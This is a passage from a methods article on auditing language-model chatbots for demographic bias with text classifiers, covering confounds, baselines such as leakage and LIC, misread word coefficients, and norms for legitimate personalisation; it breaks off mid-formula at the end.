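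A model may also react to how a prompt words the cue. Gupta and colleagues tried five formats for the same description of a developer. A neutral line of background placed before the task produced few identity markers, while "You are assisting a developer with this background" produced the most. They chose the latter to study the markers, so the percentages in the table are higher than a subtler prompt would have given.

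Adding a description can affect how many problems a model solves more than what the description says. Gemini solved fewer problems with each of the 18 descriptions than with none, although the drop was statistically significant for only one. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems with all 18. An auditor who compared replies to women with replies to a prompt that mentioned no gender could easily mistake this general effect for an effect of being a woman. The travel and library audits avoid this problem because every prompt includes a cue.

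Even then, one group's label may be longer, rarer or more formal than another's. The travel prompts use the term "gender minority", which few travellers would use to describe themselves, and the model may respond partly to the odd phrase. Using several natural wordings for each group helps, especially if the auditor trains the classifier on some wordings and tests it on others. If the classifier had learned only the model's reaction to one phrase, its accuracy would fall towards chance on the new wordings.

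### Traits that come with the cue

Eloundou and colleagues note that language models associate names with religion and age as well as sex and race. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that names also suggest class. The four models they tested ordered pairs of names from poor to rich the same way as surveyed Americans between 59% and 94% of the time, although on fewer than twenty pairs.

If the female names in an audit sound older than the male ones, a model that writes more formally to older people will seem to treat women more formally. Assigning names at random does not solve this, because the association with age comes with the name. Random assignment can show that the names caused the difference, but not which of their associations did.

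The library audits partly address the problem. Wang and colleagues drew first names without regard to race, so first names should suggest about the same mix of ages in every racial group. The suggested ages could still differ between women and men, whose first names come from separate lists covering births from 1880 to 2014. Surnames may also be more familiar for some racial groups than for others.

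The travel audit uses a more general remedy: it states the other traits in the prompt and varies them independently. The model is then less likely to infer income from ethnicity, and every ethnic group contains similar proportions of rich and poor travellers. When names are the cue, an auditor can choose names that people rate as similar in age, class and familiarity across groups, and use many for each group so that no single name has much effect on the result.

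In conversation logs, a chatbot may also adapt to a trait that is more common in one group, such as an occupation. Suppose a library chatbot writes to professors so distinctively that a classifier recognises every one of them, and otherwise treats all patrons alike. If professors make up 30% of the male patrons and 20% of the female ones, guessing "man" for professors and "woman" for everybody else is right for 30% of the men and 80% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the accuracy is 55%, the same as the highest figure for sex in the 2025 library audit. Occupation cannot explain that audit's result, because the researchers drew each patron's role independently of the name, but it could explain a similar result if a university audited its own logs.

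Comparing women and men with the same role removes the effect. It may also hide a bias, for the same reason as adjusting for topic, if the model infers a patron's sex from the occupation. To separate the two, an auditor can combine every occupation with every stated sex. If replies to nurses and engineers differ in the same way whether the prompt says "woman" or "man", the model is probably responding to the job. (Whether users want such adaptation, and whether it is fair, are separate questions.)

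### Repeated names and near-duplicate replies

Held-out data can expose memorisation only if their names or other identity words did not appear in the training data. Suppose an audit uses 40 names, and the language model recommends a different book for each one, for reasons unrelated to gender. If every name appears in both the training and the test data, a classifier can memorise which books go with women's names and be right every time. On 40 new names, it would be right about half the time.

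In the German résumé study, the classifier could in principle have learned particular names instead of gender, because Leininger and colleagues split their data by applicant profile and not by name. Holding out some of the names as well would show which it had learned. Field and Tsvetkov took a similar precaution by keeping any politician or celebrity from appearing in both their training and test data.

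Near-duplicate replies are less of a problem when each reply has its own randomly drawn cue. The public library audit has only three fixed questions, so each run of 500 contains well over a hundred answers to the same one, and many of them are probably almost identical. A classifier may memorise that a certain answer went to a woman, but an identical answer in the test run is as likely to have gone to a man. A smaller irregularity is that Wang and colleagues chose the 50 words and calculated their TF-IDF weights from all the replies, including those in the test run. Since they did not use the patrons' sex or race, this cannot raise accuracy above chance if the replies contain no signal.

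Duplicates inflate accuracy when the copies share a label for a reason other than how the model treats the group. This happens if an auditor sends the same prompt with the same name several times, or cuts one user's conversation into pieces, and then splits the results at random into training and test sets. Keeping everything from one name, user or conversation in the same set prevents this.

### Missing replies

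Auditors usually discard replies that are empty, cut off or refusals, which can remove the difference they are looking for. If a chatbot refuses one in ten requests from women and none from men, but otherwise treats them alike, a classifier can be 55% accurate when refusals are included. Without them, its accuracy falls to chance. In the GPT-5 experiment, dropping the refusals would have removed more than 98% of the replies to users who stated their gender.

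Missing replies can also create a difference. In the programming study, GPT-OSS-120B often ran out of space before it finished reasoning, so Gupta and colleagues excluded 3,928 of its 20,045 answers from most of their analyses. Three quarters of the excluded answers were to hard problems. The losses ranged from 177 answers for one described developer to 228 for another, out of 1,055 each. If both developers otherwise received the same answers, the one with fewer losses would have more answers to hard problems left. A classifier that recognised the extra problems could in principle be about 53% accurate, a margin over chance as large as most of those for sex in the library audits.

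The prompt without a description had the most unfinished answers, 275, which complicates the study's comparison of correctness. GPT-OSS-120B solved 36.7% of the problems without a description and an average of 41.2% with one. Both percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 1,055, so they appear to count unfinished answers as failures. Excluding those answers raises the rates to about 49.6% and 51.0% and narrows the gap from 4.5 points to 1.4. The first comparison mixes mistakes with answers that ran out of space, while the second favours the prompt without a description, because its finished answers probably include fewer hard problems.

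The best protection is to have no missing replies. No generation failed in the 2026 library audit, but in the 2025 audit the researchers lost about a fifth of Gemini's replies to failures and duplicates. When losses are unavoidable, an auditor should count them separately for each group and keep refusals in the data as replies. It also helps to repeat the analysis on only the questions the model answered for every group, so that each group's replies cover the same questions.

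## What should the accuracy be compared with besides chance?

Chance is the right baseline only if a fair system's responses would carry no information about the user's group. An audit that assigns identity cues at random meets this condition if the cue should make no difference to the response. Chance is the wrong baseline when the groups give the system different inputs, for example when women and men ask a chatbot about different topics.

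*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) trains a TF-IDF classifier to guess patients' recorded race from summaries written by language models. The five groups are equally common, so chance accuracy is 20%, and the classifier beats it for every summarising method. But the patients' records may already differ by race, for instance because some illnesses are more common in some groups, and a faithful summary would preserve part of that difference. To find out what the models added, an auditor needs to know how accurately a classifier can guess race from the records themselves.

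### Leakage and bias amplification

Image recognition researchers met this problem early, because photographs of women and men differ in more than the people in them. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018; not the Wang of the library audits) studied models that list the objects in a photograph or name the activity. In COCO, a collection of photographs with human labels for 80 kinds of object, plates appear with women more often than with men, so even a perfect list of objects gives a clue to the person's gender. The paper measured whether a model's output gives a stronger clue than the human labels do.

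1. They trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the human labels. Its accuracy on held-out photographs is the dataset leakage, λ_D.
2. They trained a second classifier on the model's outputs. Its accuracy is the model leakage, λ_M.
3. Random mistakes hide gender, and the model makes many mistakes. They therefore flipped human labels at random until these were as inaccurate as the model's, and measured the leakage again. This gives λ_D(a), where a is the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented objects.
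4. They subtracted one from the other to get the bias amplification:

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

For COCO, the classifier's accuracy was 67.72% with the human labels and 70.46% with the model's outputs, a difference of less than three points. Adding random errors to the human labels lowered the accuracy to 60.53%, so the bias amplification is 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points. The table also includes imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities. For the balanced versions, the researchers discarded photographs until each label appeared about equally often with women and men. All figures are percentages, and chance is 50%.

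| Photographs | Human labels | Human labels with random errors | Model's outputs | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing the data removed most of the gender information from the human labels but hardly changed the amplification. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features are the cause. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear with women more often than with men, a model may learn to predict cooking from the presence of a child, and so predict it more often for women.

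The human labels are yes-or-no, but the second classifier received the model's numerical score for every label, which contains more detail. Some of the amplification may come from this difference in format, especially for imSitu, where each photograph has a single human label. Each measured leakage is also only a lower bound, so the difference between the two may be higher or lower than the true amplification.

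*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), for example, still uses the measure. But high leakage is a poor guide to how well a model serves each group. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), a model trained on balanced data leaked about as much through its internal features as models trained on skewed data, although its accuracy for its worst-served group was much higher than theirs.

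### Captions and the LIC score

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, extended the subtraction to free text. They compared model-written and human-written captions for the same COCO photographs. In both sets they masked words that reveal gender, such as "woman". They also replaced every word in the human captions that the model never used with an unknown-word marker, because people use a wider vocabulary than captioning models. They then trained one gender classifier on each set.

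Their score, LIC (leakage for image captioning), also takes account of the classifier's confidence. For N captions,

LIC_M = (1/N) × the sum of s over the captions whose gender the classifier guesses correctly

where s is the probability it gave to the correct gender. LIC_D is the same quantity for the human captions, and LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D. A classifier with no information is right half the time with a confidence of one half, so it scores 0.25, or 25 on the published scale.

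For the captioning model OSCAR, the score was 48.5 for the model's captions (LIC_M) and 39.3 for human captions (LIC_D), so the difference (LIC) was 9.2. The no-information score was 25, so comparing OSCAR only with chance would have attributed 23.5 points to the model, even though the human captions were already 14.3 points above chance.

All nine models had a positive LIC in the main test, and the table shows four of them. The last column repeats the measurement with a different sentence encoder, the network that turns a caption into numbers for the classifier. The main test used an LSTM, a small network trained from scratch, and the repeat used BERT, a larger network already trained on other texts.

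| Captioning model | LIC_M | LIC_D | LIC | LIC with fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| NIC+ | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| OSCAR | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| NIC+Equalizer | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 | 7.3 |

NIC+Equalizer, which was modified to reduce gender bias, scored highest. It got people's gender wrong less often than NIC+ (7.7% vs. 12.9% of the time), but the rest of the wording in its captions revealed more about gender.

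Hirota and colleagues called LIC robust to the choice of encoder because NIC still scored lowest and NIC+Equalizer highest when the encoder changed. But that ranking doesn't show whether NIC amplifies bias at all, and the results on that question differ between the two encoders. BERT detected much more gender information in the human captions, which raised the baseline by about eight points.

### The criticism of 2025

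*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) tested 13 captioning models with six encoders trained from scratch. Every model had a positive LIC with at least one encoder and a negative LIC with another, though some of these scores were tiny. With two of the encoders, all 26 scores were within 0.003 of zero. We would expect such scores if the classifiers had learned nothing from either set of captions, so an auditor should always report both accuracies as well as their difference.

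Nair and colleagues also criticise how LIC treats rare words. If a model never writes "tire" or "diaper", LIC makes the human captions "a person changing a tire" and "a person changing a diaper" identical, so the human baseline looks less gendered than it is. Replacing each missing word with the closest word the model uses raised the human captions' score by 4% to 6% on average.

Their main objection is that LIC cannot locate the source of amplification. Suppose a model writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often. It may add knives when it sees women, or assume that a person with a knife is a woman, and the two faults need different training data to correct. Their alternative, DBAC (directional bias amplification in captioning), has a separate score for each direction. For the effect of gender on objects, they mask the gender words, measure how well a classifier guesses gender (Q), and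 calculate

ω = Q × P(object) / P(gender)

for the model's captions and for the human ones. P is how common the object or gender is. The score is

DBAC = (ω_model − ω_human) / (ω_model + ω_human)

which lies between −1 and 1. For the other direction, they mask the object words. They report that all 13 models were less biased than the human captions in choosing objects given a gender, but that eight were more biased in choosing a gender given the objects.

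Nair and colleagues' own tables do not support their claim that DBAC is the only reliable measure for captions. For six of the 13 models, the gender score has one sign with all six encoders trained from scratch and the opposite sign with all four pre-trained encoders. Their evidence of stability is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which becomes very large when the mean is near zero. For OSCAR, the coefficient is 32.52 for LIC and 0.20 for DBAC, but the standard deviations are similar, at about 0.020 and 0.024 when recalculated from the published scores.

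### Distinguishability in news summaries

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, avoided subtraction by controlling the model's input. They first showed that real news articles would mislead, because in two standard collections 62% and 74% of gendered words are male, and articles that mostly mention men are more often about sport and those that mostly mention women more often about family.

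They then scored some simple summarisers by the total variation distance between the shares of male and female words in their summaries and an even split. On one collection, a program that picked sentences at random scored 0.15, while a program built to be sexist, which favoured male words in sports articles and female words in family articles, scored only 0.02. When the articles' own shares replaced the even split as the baseline, the random program scored 0.02 and the sexist one 0.10. But a program that merely took more sentences from sports articles than from family articles scored 0.14, so changing the baseline was not enough.

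Steen and Markert therefore took 683 news articles and rewrote each one 20 times, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that everyone in a version was male or everyone was female. To measure distinguishability, they masked names and made pronouns neutral in the summaries. For each summary, they calculated its average similarity to other summaries of the same article with the same gender, and to those with the other gender. A summary is distinguishable if the first average is higher. The score is

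2 × (share of distinguishable summaries) − 1

so 0 means chance and 1 means every summary is closer to its own group. They measured similarity both by word counts and with a network that represents meaning.

The highest score was 0.24, for a version of the summariser BART, which corresponds to 62% accuracy. Three sizes of the chat model Llama-2 scored between 0.04 and 0.09. Automatic ratings showed no meaningful difference in quality between summaries about women and about men, but reading the most distinguishable summaries did reveal a difference. That version of BART had called someone the "first woman" or "first female" in a post 23 times, without support in the article, but had written "first man" only once and "first male" never. These 23 cases are too small a fraction of its 13,660 summaries to explain most of the score.

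Each article appears in matched versions, so a classifier cannot infer the group from the article itself, and chance is a suitable baseline, as it is in a chatbot audit with random names. Other baselines can still help an auditor interpret the result, and they are necessary for audits of conversation logs.

### The prompts alone

An auditor can train the same classifier on the users' prompts after removing the identity cue. In a randomised audit, its accuracy should be at chance. Higher accuracy suggests a mistake, such as a cue that the auditor failed to remove or topics that differ between the groups.

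In conversation logs, a classifier's accuracy on the prompts alone estimates how much the questions reveal about the user's demographic group. If the replies depend only on the questions, then by the data processing inequality an ideal classifier cannot do better on the replies than on the questions. A real classifier can, because a user may ask "Why does this crash?" and get a reply full of words about databases, which make the topic easier for a word-counting classifier to detect. The auditor should therefore make the prompt classifier as strong as possible before treating higher accuracy on the replies as evidence of unequal treatment.

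Even if a classifier predicts users' sex equally well from topics and from replies, the chatbot may still treat men and women differently. Suppose the topic classifier is 70% accurate, and the chatbot opens 70% of its replies to women and 30% of its replies to men with "Gladly", whatever the topic. If the replies are otherwise too brief to reveal the topic, the reply classifier also reaches 70%, but it does so by detecting "Gladly". Like other adjustments for topic, this baseline also misses unequal treatment when the chatbot infers the user's sex from the question.

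### Two halves of the same group

If an auditor splits the replies to women into two random halves and trains a classifier to tell the halves apart, the classifier should be right about half the time. Repeating the split shows how much accuracy varies by chance, much as a permutation test does. The test that compares women with men should use the same number of replies. With 1,250 replies to women, each half has 625, so the auditor should compare 625 replies to women with 625 to men.

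A more revealing baseline is a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing responses to two sets of names of the same sex, since a model may respond differently to individual names for reasons unrelated to sex. If a classifier can distinguish responses to two sets of women's names with 56% accuracy, then 57% accuracy at distinguishing responses to women's and men's names is weak evidence of an effect of sex.

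The German résumé study by Leininger and colleagues contains a similar check, because it used the same 40 names to signal both gender and ethnicity. The classifiers predicted gender with 82.5% accuracy for ChatGPT and 87.7% for Gemini, but ethnicity with only 50.0% and 52.1%. If they had memorised how the models treated particular names, they should have done well on ethnicity too, which largely removes the concern that they learned names instead of gender.

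Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how a same-group comparison can prevent a false conclusion. They asked five models to rank job, loan and medical cases, then asked what each request was for. When the models chose from a list of answers, they identified 70% of the disguised bias tests as fairness tests. But they also gave that answer for 74% of placebo requests, in which all the names came from one demographic group. When the models had to answer in their own words, they identified 2% of the disguised tests.

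A baseline that compares random halves of one group can reveal noise and faults in the analysis, but not topic differences or repeated identity words, because both halves share the same topics and identity.

### Human answers

The closest equivalent of LIC would be to have librarians answer the same emails, with the same names, and subtract the classifier's accuracy on their replies from its accuracy on the chatbot's. The difference would show whether replacing librarians with the chatbot makes a patron's group easier or harder to detect.

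Comparing the classifier's accuracy on a chatbot's responses with its accuracy on human librarians' responses would not show whether either treats people fairly. Suppose librarians offer a follow-up appointment to 80% of patrons with White-sounding names and 60% of those with Black-sounding names. If a chatbot did the same, the difference in accuracy would be zero. It would also be zero if the chatbot reversed the two percentages, because accuracy doesn't show which group is treated better. This is a real risk because several audits of human librarians found worse service for some groups.

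The same weakness affects *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of students' work. It measures amplification as the gap in high-score rates between English learners and other students in the model's scores, minus the same gap in the labelled data. If the labellers marked English learners too harshly, a model that reproduced their scores exactly would show no amplification.

An auditor can reduce the problem by hiding names and other identity cues from the human writers. For conversation logs, their replies would then show how much group information a good answer to each question contains, although the writers might still infer a user's group from the question itself. People's replies also differ from a chatbot's in length and vocabulary, which can change a classifier's accuracy for reasons unrelated to fairness.

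### A harmless attribute

Language models react to many irrelevant details. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models prompts such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and checked whether the answer was closer in meaning to koalas than the answer to "His favorite food is" alone. This would happen half the time by chance, but it happened more often for every model, even when the two sentences were about different people. A classifier could probably also tell koala lovers from other users by the responses they get, though nobody would consider that difference discrimination.

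An auditor can measure how accurately a classifier guesses something harmless, such as a favourite colour, and compare that with its accuracy for ethnicity. The two attributes need the same number of equally common groups, and the prompt must signal them equally strongly, ideally in the same kind of sentence and the same position. Comparing a stated hobby with a race that only a surname implies would be misleading. Tonneau and colleagues found that audits using a single kind of cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of racial differences in 32.4% of cases.

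The harmless attribute must also be unrelated to the group. A hobby like flower arranging, for example, would itself be a gender cue. When Chen and colleagues wrote that someone had walked past a place or thing stereotypically associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, the share of answers calling that person female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%.

Vohra and Ravikiran used such a comparison when models ranked four applications that were identical except for names signalling race. The models tied all four every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race and don't show special care to avoid racial bias.

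If ethnicity is much easier to guess from the responses than an equally prominent favourite colour, the responses depend on ethnicity more than they usually depend on irrelevant details. If the two are equally easy to guess, ethnicity gets no special treatment, but Black and White travellers may still get different itineraries. That can be objectionable even if itineraries also differ by favourite colour.

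## What do the most predictive words show?

Auditors look at the words that best predict the group to find out what differs between the groups' responses, which no baseline can show. These words can reveal faults that an accuracy figure would not, such as recommendations for restaurants that do not exist. But auditors can easily misread both the words and the numbers attached to them.

### How auditors rank the words

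Ren and colleagues ranked words by their weights in the classifier. When a classifier beat chance significantly, Wang and colleagues fitted a second logistic regression without the classifier's penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls weights towards zero, so the usual significance tests don't apply. Without it, each word gets a coefficient, β, and a p-value for the hypothesis that the true β is zero.

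If the probability that a reply went to a man is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Raising a word's TF-IDF value by one unit, with all other words unchanged, multiplies the odds by e^β, where β is the word's coefficient. This multiplier is the word's odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.69 about doubles the odds, and one of −0.69 about halves them.

Wang and colleagues show the results in a volcano plot, where each point is a word. A word's horizontal position is its coefficient and its height is −log₁₀(p), so a word with a p-value of 0.001 has a height of 3. Words that are both strongly predictive and statistically significant appear in the upper left and upper right corners.

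### "Dear" and the figure of 2,700

In Llama-3.1's academic library replies, "dear" was the only word that passed both tests for sex. Its coefficient was −7.91, negative because the researchers coded women as 0 and men as 1. Since e^7.91 is about 2,700, they wrote in 2025 that "dear" makes a female recipient roughly 2,700 times more likely.

Their own percentages give a very different result. "Dear" appeared in 66.2% of the replies to women and 48.4% of the replies to men, so the odds ratio is

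(66.2 / 33.8) / (48.4 / 51.6) = 1.96 / 0.94 ≈ 2.1

With equal numbers of women and men, about 58% of the replies with "dear" went to women, compared with 40% of the replies without it. If the odds ratio really were 2,700 and half of all replies contained "dear", a classifier that looked only for that word would be right about 98% of the time, but the trained classifier was right 55% of the time.

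The mistake is in the unit. The coefficient describes a rise of one whole unit in the TF-IDF value of "dear", and a single "dear" in a reply of some 220 words adds far less than that. TF-IDF software usually scales each reply's numbers so that their squares add up to 1. "Dear" can then reach a value of 1 only in a reply that contains no other word from the vocabulary. If one "dear" typically adds 0.093, the exponent is 7.91 × 0.093 = 0.74, and e^0.74 is about 2.1. (The 0.093 is simply the value that reconciles the two figures. They need not agree exactly, because the regression also holds the other words constant.)

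One version of the 2026 follow-up repeats the figure of 2,700. Another gives a coefficient of −5.96, or an odds ratio of about 390, which Wang and colleagues now correctly describe as per unit of TF-IDF weight. The underlying percentages are almost the same as before, 66.1% and 48.4%, and still give an odds ratio of 2.1. The coefficient probably shrank because the vocabulary was cut from 120 words to 50. With fewer words in the scaled total, each "dear" has a higher value, so a smaller coefficient produces the same effect. An odds ratio that depends this heavily on the length of the word list is a poor measure of how the model treats women.

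The unit also weakens the audits' test of practical importance. Wang and colleagues disregard coefficients below 0.69 in size, on the grounds that such a word would not double or halve the odds. But if one occurrence adds 0.093 to the word's feature value, a coefficient of 0.69 means that the occurrence changes the odds by only about 7%. The test therefore excludes very little, and words are selected almost entirely by their p-values.

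Coefficients for the patron's role are even larger. For "dear", they range from −60.9 for Gemini's replies to faculty to +53.6 for GPT-4o's replies to graduate students, both compared with undergraduates. Reading +53.6 as the effect of a single "dear" would give an odds ratio of about 2 × 10²³. Publishing the share of replies in each group that contain the word would prevent such misreadings.

### Words that share or swap weight

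A coefficient can also mislead because words occur together. Suppose an assistant writes half of its replies formally, depending on the question rather than the user's sex, and ends every formal reply with "regards". It also uses "dear" more often with women.

| Reply contains | To women | To men |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear" and "regards" | 45% | 35% |
| "Regards" only | 5% | 15% |
| "Dear" only | 15% | 5% |
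| Neither | 35% | 45% |

Half of the replies to women and half of the replies to men contain "regards". But a logistic regression on the presence of "dear" and "regards" gives "regards" an odds ratio of 0.43 for a female recipient, which would pass the library audits' test of importance. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the assistant signs off more formally to men. "Regards" gets its weight because it marks a reply as formal, and "dear" is weaker evidence of a female recipient in formal replies than in informal ones. "Dear" appears in 15% of informal replies to women and 5% of those to men, which makes it strong evidence, but in formal replies the rates are 45% and 35%, which makes it weak evidence.

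*Explainable AI needs formalization* demonstrates the same effect with two correlated measurements, only one of which is related to the group. The best linear classifier uses the unrelated measurement to cancel out shared noise and can give it an arbitrarily large weight. Neuroscientists face this problem when they interpret classifiers of brain signals. *The Decision Decoding ToolBOX (DDTBOX)*, which describes software for such work, warns that raw weights are "prone to erroneous interpretations" and offers a correction by Haufe and colleagues that measures how each feature varies with the classifier's score. In the example, the correction reduces the value for "regards" almost to zero.

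The weight a classifier gives a word can also depend on which other words carry the same information. *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* notes that a classifier may use one of several overlapping inputs and set the others to zero. This happens with a penalty that favours short lists of features. The travel audit's penalty tends to spread the weight across overlapping words instead. Its words for African American travellers include "soul" (5.80), "chicken" (3.06), "fried" (2.38) and "waffles" (1.90), which often come from the same restaurant recommendation, so their separate ranks mean little. With no penalty, two words that nearly always appear together can both be statistically insignificant, because their effects cannot be separated.

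A classifier can beat chance even when no single word differs significantly between the groups. If 100 words occurred independently of one another, each in 51% of the replies to one sex and 49% of the replies to the other, an ideal classifier using all of them would be about 58% accurate. But with 1,250 replies to each sex, a gap of two percentage points is only one standard error. A test corrected for 100 words requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, so each word would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

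Wang and colleagues suggest that such a diffuse signal explains Llama-3.1's one significant result for race in 2025, where no individual word passed the threshold. We would also expect an empty volcano plot if that result was due to chance.

### Reading the words in context

Ren and colleagues went back to the itineraries to see how the model used the most predictive words, which a ranking does not show. They found that "accessible", a highly predictive word for gender minority travellers, occurred mostly in recommendations for older people within that group. "Delighted", a highly predictive word for women, usually appeared in the opening sentence, while "cozy" and "charming" described hotels and neighbourhoods. Some other highly predictive words only restated the traveller's identity.

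The researchers say less about the negative weights, which can be just as informative. Of the 20 words with the largest weights for white travellers, 18 are negative, including "Harlem", "soul", "Chinatown", "heritage" and "safety". Only "details" and "burger" are positive. The classifier recognised white travellers mainly by the absence of certain words from their itineraries. This fits a model that treats a white traveller as the default and adds an ethnic theme for everyone else, although "burger" might suggest a theme for white travellers too.

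Researchers can easily find a plausible explanation for almost any word. Ren and colleagues attribute "solo", a leading word for women, partly to the study's focus on people travelling alone. But every request said that the user was travelling alone, and "solo" has a large negative weight for men, so the study's focus cannot explain why the models used the word more for women. Ren and colleagues also suggest that the models were giving women safety advice, which is more convincing.

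The interpretation of "dear" in the library audit is weaker. With undergraduates as the baseline, the word's average coefficient across the models is +6.0 for graduate students and negative for the four other roles. Wang and colleagues explain this first by the formality of "dear", which shows graduate students respect without too much distance, and later by its warmth, which suits people who are being mentored. But both explanations are for a pattern that most of the models do not follow. The average is positive only because of GPT-4o's coefficient of +53.6. Llama-3.1 and Gemini used "dear" less with graduate students than with undergraduates, and Ministral showed no difference.

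### What a function-word test can show

In 2024, Ren and colleagues restricted the classifier to function words and searched the most predictive ones for disrespectful terms. They found none, but the list consisted of words such as "had", "isn't" and "because", so a model could insult every member of one group without changing the result.

A function-word test also cannot show that a model is free of stereotyping. It excludes content words, which include the names of recommended places and words that convey much of the tone, such as "delighted", "wonderful" and "cozy".

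If a classifier can predict a user's group from function words with above-chance accuracy, the groups' responses differ in grammar or phrasing. For example, a model might give one group more warnings containing "shouldn't". Ren and colleagues could not explain why their function-word classifier still predicted gender well above chance, and the most predictive words offer little help.

Function words can also reflect subject matter. "Had" has a positive weight for African American travellers and a negative one for Asian travellers. The word "history" also appears more in African American travellers' itineraries, and descriptions of the past use past-tense verbs, so "had" may come from a museum recommendation. It may also be noise, since the accuracy for ethnicity was barely above chance. Finding out would require reading the sentences that contain "had".

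Wang and colleagues report that function words in the library replies predicted race no better than content words. This result makes a large racial difference in phrasing less likely, but it gives little information about which sources the models recommended.

### False listings and a stray year

The 73 false restaurant listings, all given to African American travellers, are the strongest argument for reading the most predictive words. Ren and colleagues found them through "caldwell's", the last of the 20 words listed for that group. Llama-3-70b had used the name Ben Caldwell for a soul food restaurant in Leimert Park, a centre of Black culture in Los Angeles, with meals priced at $15 to $25. It also used the name for other restaurants, such as "Ben Caldwell's Lighthouse Restaurant".

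The classifier's accuracy could not have revealed this. The listings appeared in at most 1.2% of the 6,000 responses and could have raised the accuracy for ethnicity by less than one percentage point. They probably raised it by much less, since the classifier would have identified the same travellers' ethnicity from "Leimert" and "soul".

The problem looks much more serious for the people it affected. Llama-3-70b answered about 2,000 requests, and roughly 125 of those would have come from African American travellers going to Los Angeles. If all 73 listings were in those answers, they averaged more than one for every two itineraries, though some itineraries probably contained several.

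The same model also inserted "2019" into sentences where it had no meaning, such as advice to book "in advance, 2019, especially for The Purple Pig". The cause is unknown. Ren and colleagues report 106 cases, although their counts by group (95 for gender minority travellers, five for women and four for men) add up to 104. The gender minority group accounts for about 90% of the cases with either total. A stray "2019" makes the advice look careless but does less harm than a false restaurant, which can send a traveller to the wrong place. Yet "2019" has a larger weight (2.04) than "caldwell's" (1.55), so an auditor cannot judge how serious a fault is from its weight.

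The 73 listings also do not show that African American travellers got more false recommendations overall. The ranking exposed this error because the model kept repeating one name. The travel audit dropped any word that appeared in fewer than five responses, so it would have missed 73 invented restaurants that each had a different name. To compare error rates, an auditor would have to check a random sample of each group's recommendations to see whether the places exist.

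### Safeguards against reading too much into a list

Auditors can avoid choosing explanations that suit them by having several people interpret the most predictive words without knowing which group received each response. For each word, the auditor draws sentences from all groups, removes identity words, shuffles the sentences and asks the readers to classify independently how the word is used. A sentence about a women's hostel will still reveal the group, but most sentences will not. If the readers often disagree about whether "dear" is warm or formal, neither interpretation is reliable. The auditor can also include a word list produced from shuffled group labels, without telling the readers which list is real. If they explain that list just as confidently, there is little reason to trust their explanations of the real one.

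It also helps to choose the categories before looking at the results. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), a study of messages targeted by gender and age, counts words from lists of stereotypical traits and calculates an odds ratio for each category. It adds one to the counts so that a zero does not make the ratio infinite, as 73 listings against none would. Gupta and colleagues applied their fixed categories of identity markers to both the models' reasoning and their final responses. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the responses than in the reasoning, a difference that ranking words from the responses alone could not have shown. Fixed lists miss words nobody thought to include, such as "2019", so they work best alongside an open search.

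The auditor should use fresh responses to test whatever the search finds. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) lists the words that most distinguish messages written by Llama 3.3 in a female and a male condition. "Dear" appears 12 times in the female condition and once in the male one. A search through a whole vocabulary will often produce a gap like this by chance. But the gap would be fairly good evidence for someone who had chosen "dear" beforehand because of the library audit, since 13 independent occurrences would split at least this unevenly by chance only about once in 300 tries.

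A small sample would be enough to check the library result. If the true rates are 66% and 48%, 150 new replies to women and 150 to men would reveal the difference about nine times out of ten. The academic replies in the 2026 audit are probably not new, but its public library replies are, and no word in them distinguished replies to women from replies to men. Llama-3.1's preference for "dear" with women therefore seems to depend on the kind of request.

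## When is a difference between groups legitimate personalisation?

Whether a difference between groups is legitimate personalisation depends on a norm for how the assistant ought to treat people. Wang and colleagues relied on such a norm in the 2025 library audit. They considered it good manners when the margin for a patron's role reached 38 points, but called a 5-point margin for sex a slight bias.

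An auditor should write the norm down before the test, in terms that a result could violate. Wang and colleagues nearly did this. Before presenting their findings, they explain that librarians are typically more formal with faculty and outside users, list "Dear" as a mark of formality, and expect a fair model to follow such conventions. On average, though, the models used "dear" less with faculty and outside users than with undergraduates. The researchers did not count this against the models, but called it a "sophisticated formality strategy" in which the closing "regards" replaces "dear". Because more use of "dear" with faculty would also have fitted their expectation, the comparison barely tested it.

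They also treat adaptation to role as a concern when people do it, citing a 2006 audit in which Shachaf and Horowitz found that librarians often gave faculty and enrolled students more attentive service than alumni, staff and outsiders. The two judgements can be reconciled, because attention matters more to a patron than a greeting does. But then the norm should make that distinction, for example: "The assistant may change its vocabulary with the patron's role, but it must recommend equally good sources to everyone." An auditor could check the second requirement by having librarians grade the sources without seeing the patron's role.

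### Four norms

The simplest norm is strict parity, the demographic parity that classifier audits test for. Under this norm, nobody has to decide which differences are harmless, and no user is worse off because the model guessed wrong about them. But a single distribution of responses may suit some groups better than others.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues propose that a system should treat people similarly if they are similar in the respects that matter for the task. For any two users x and y,

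D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

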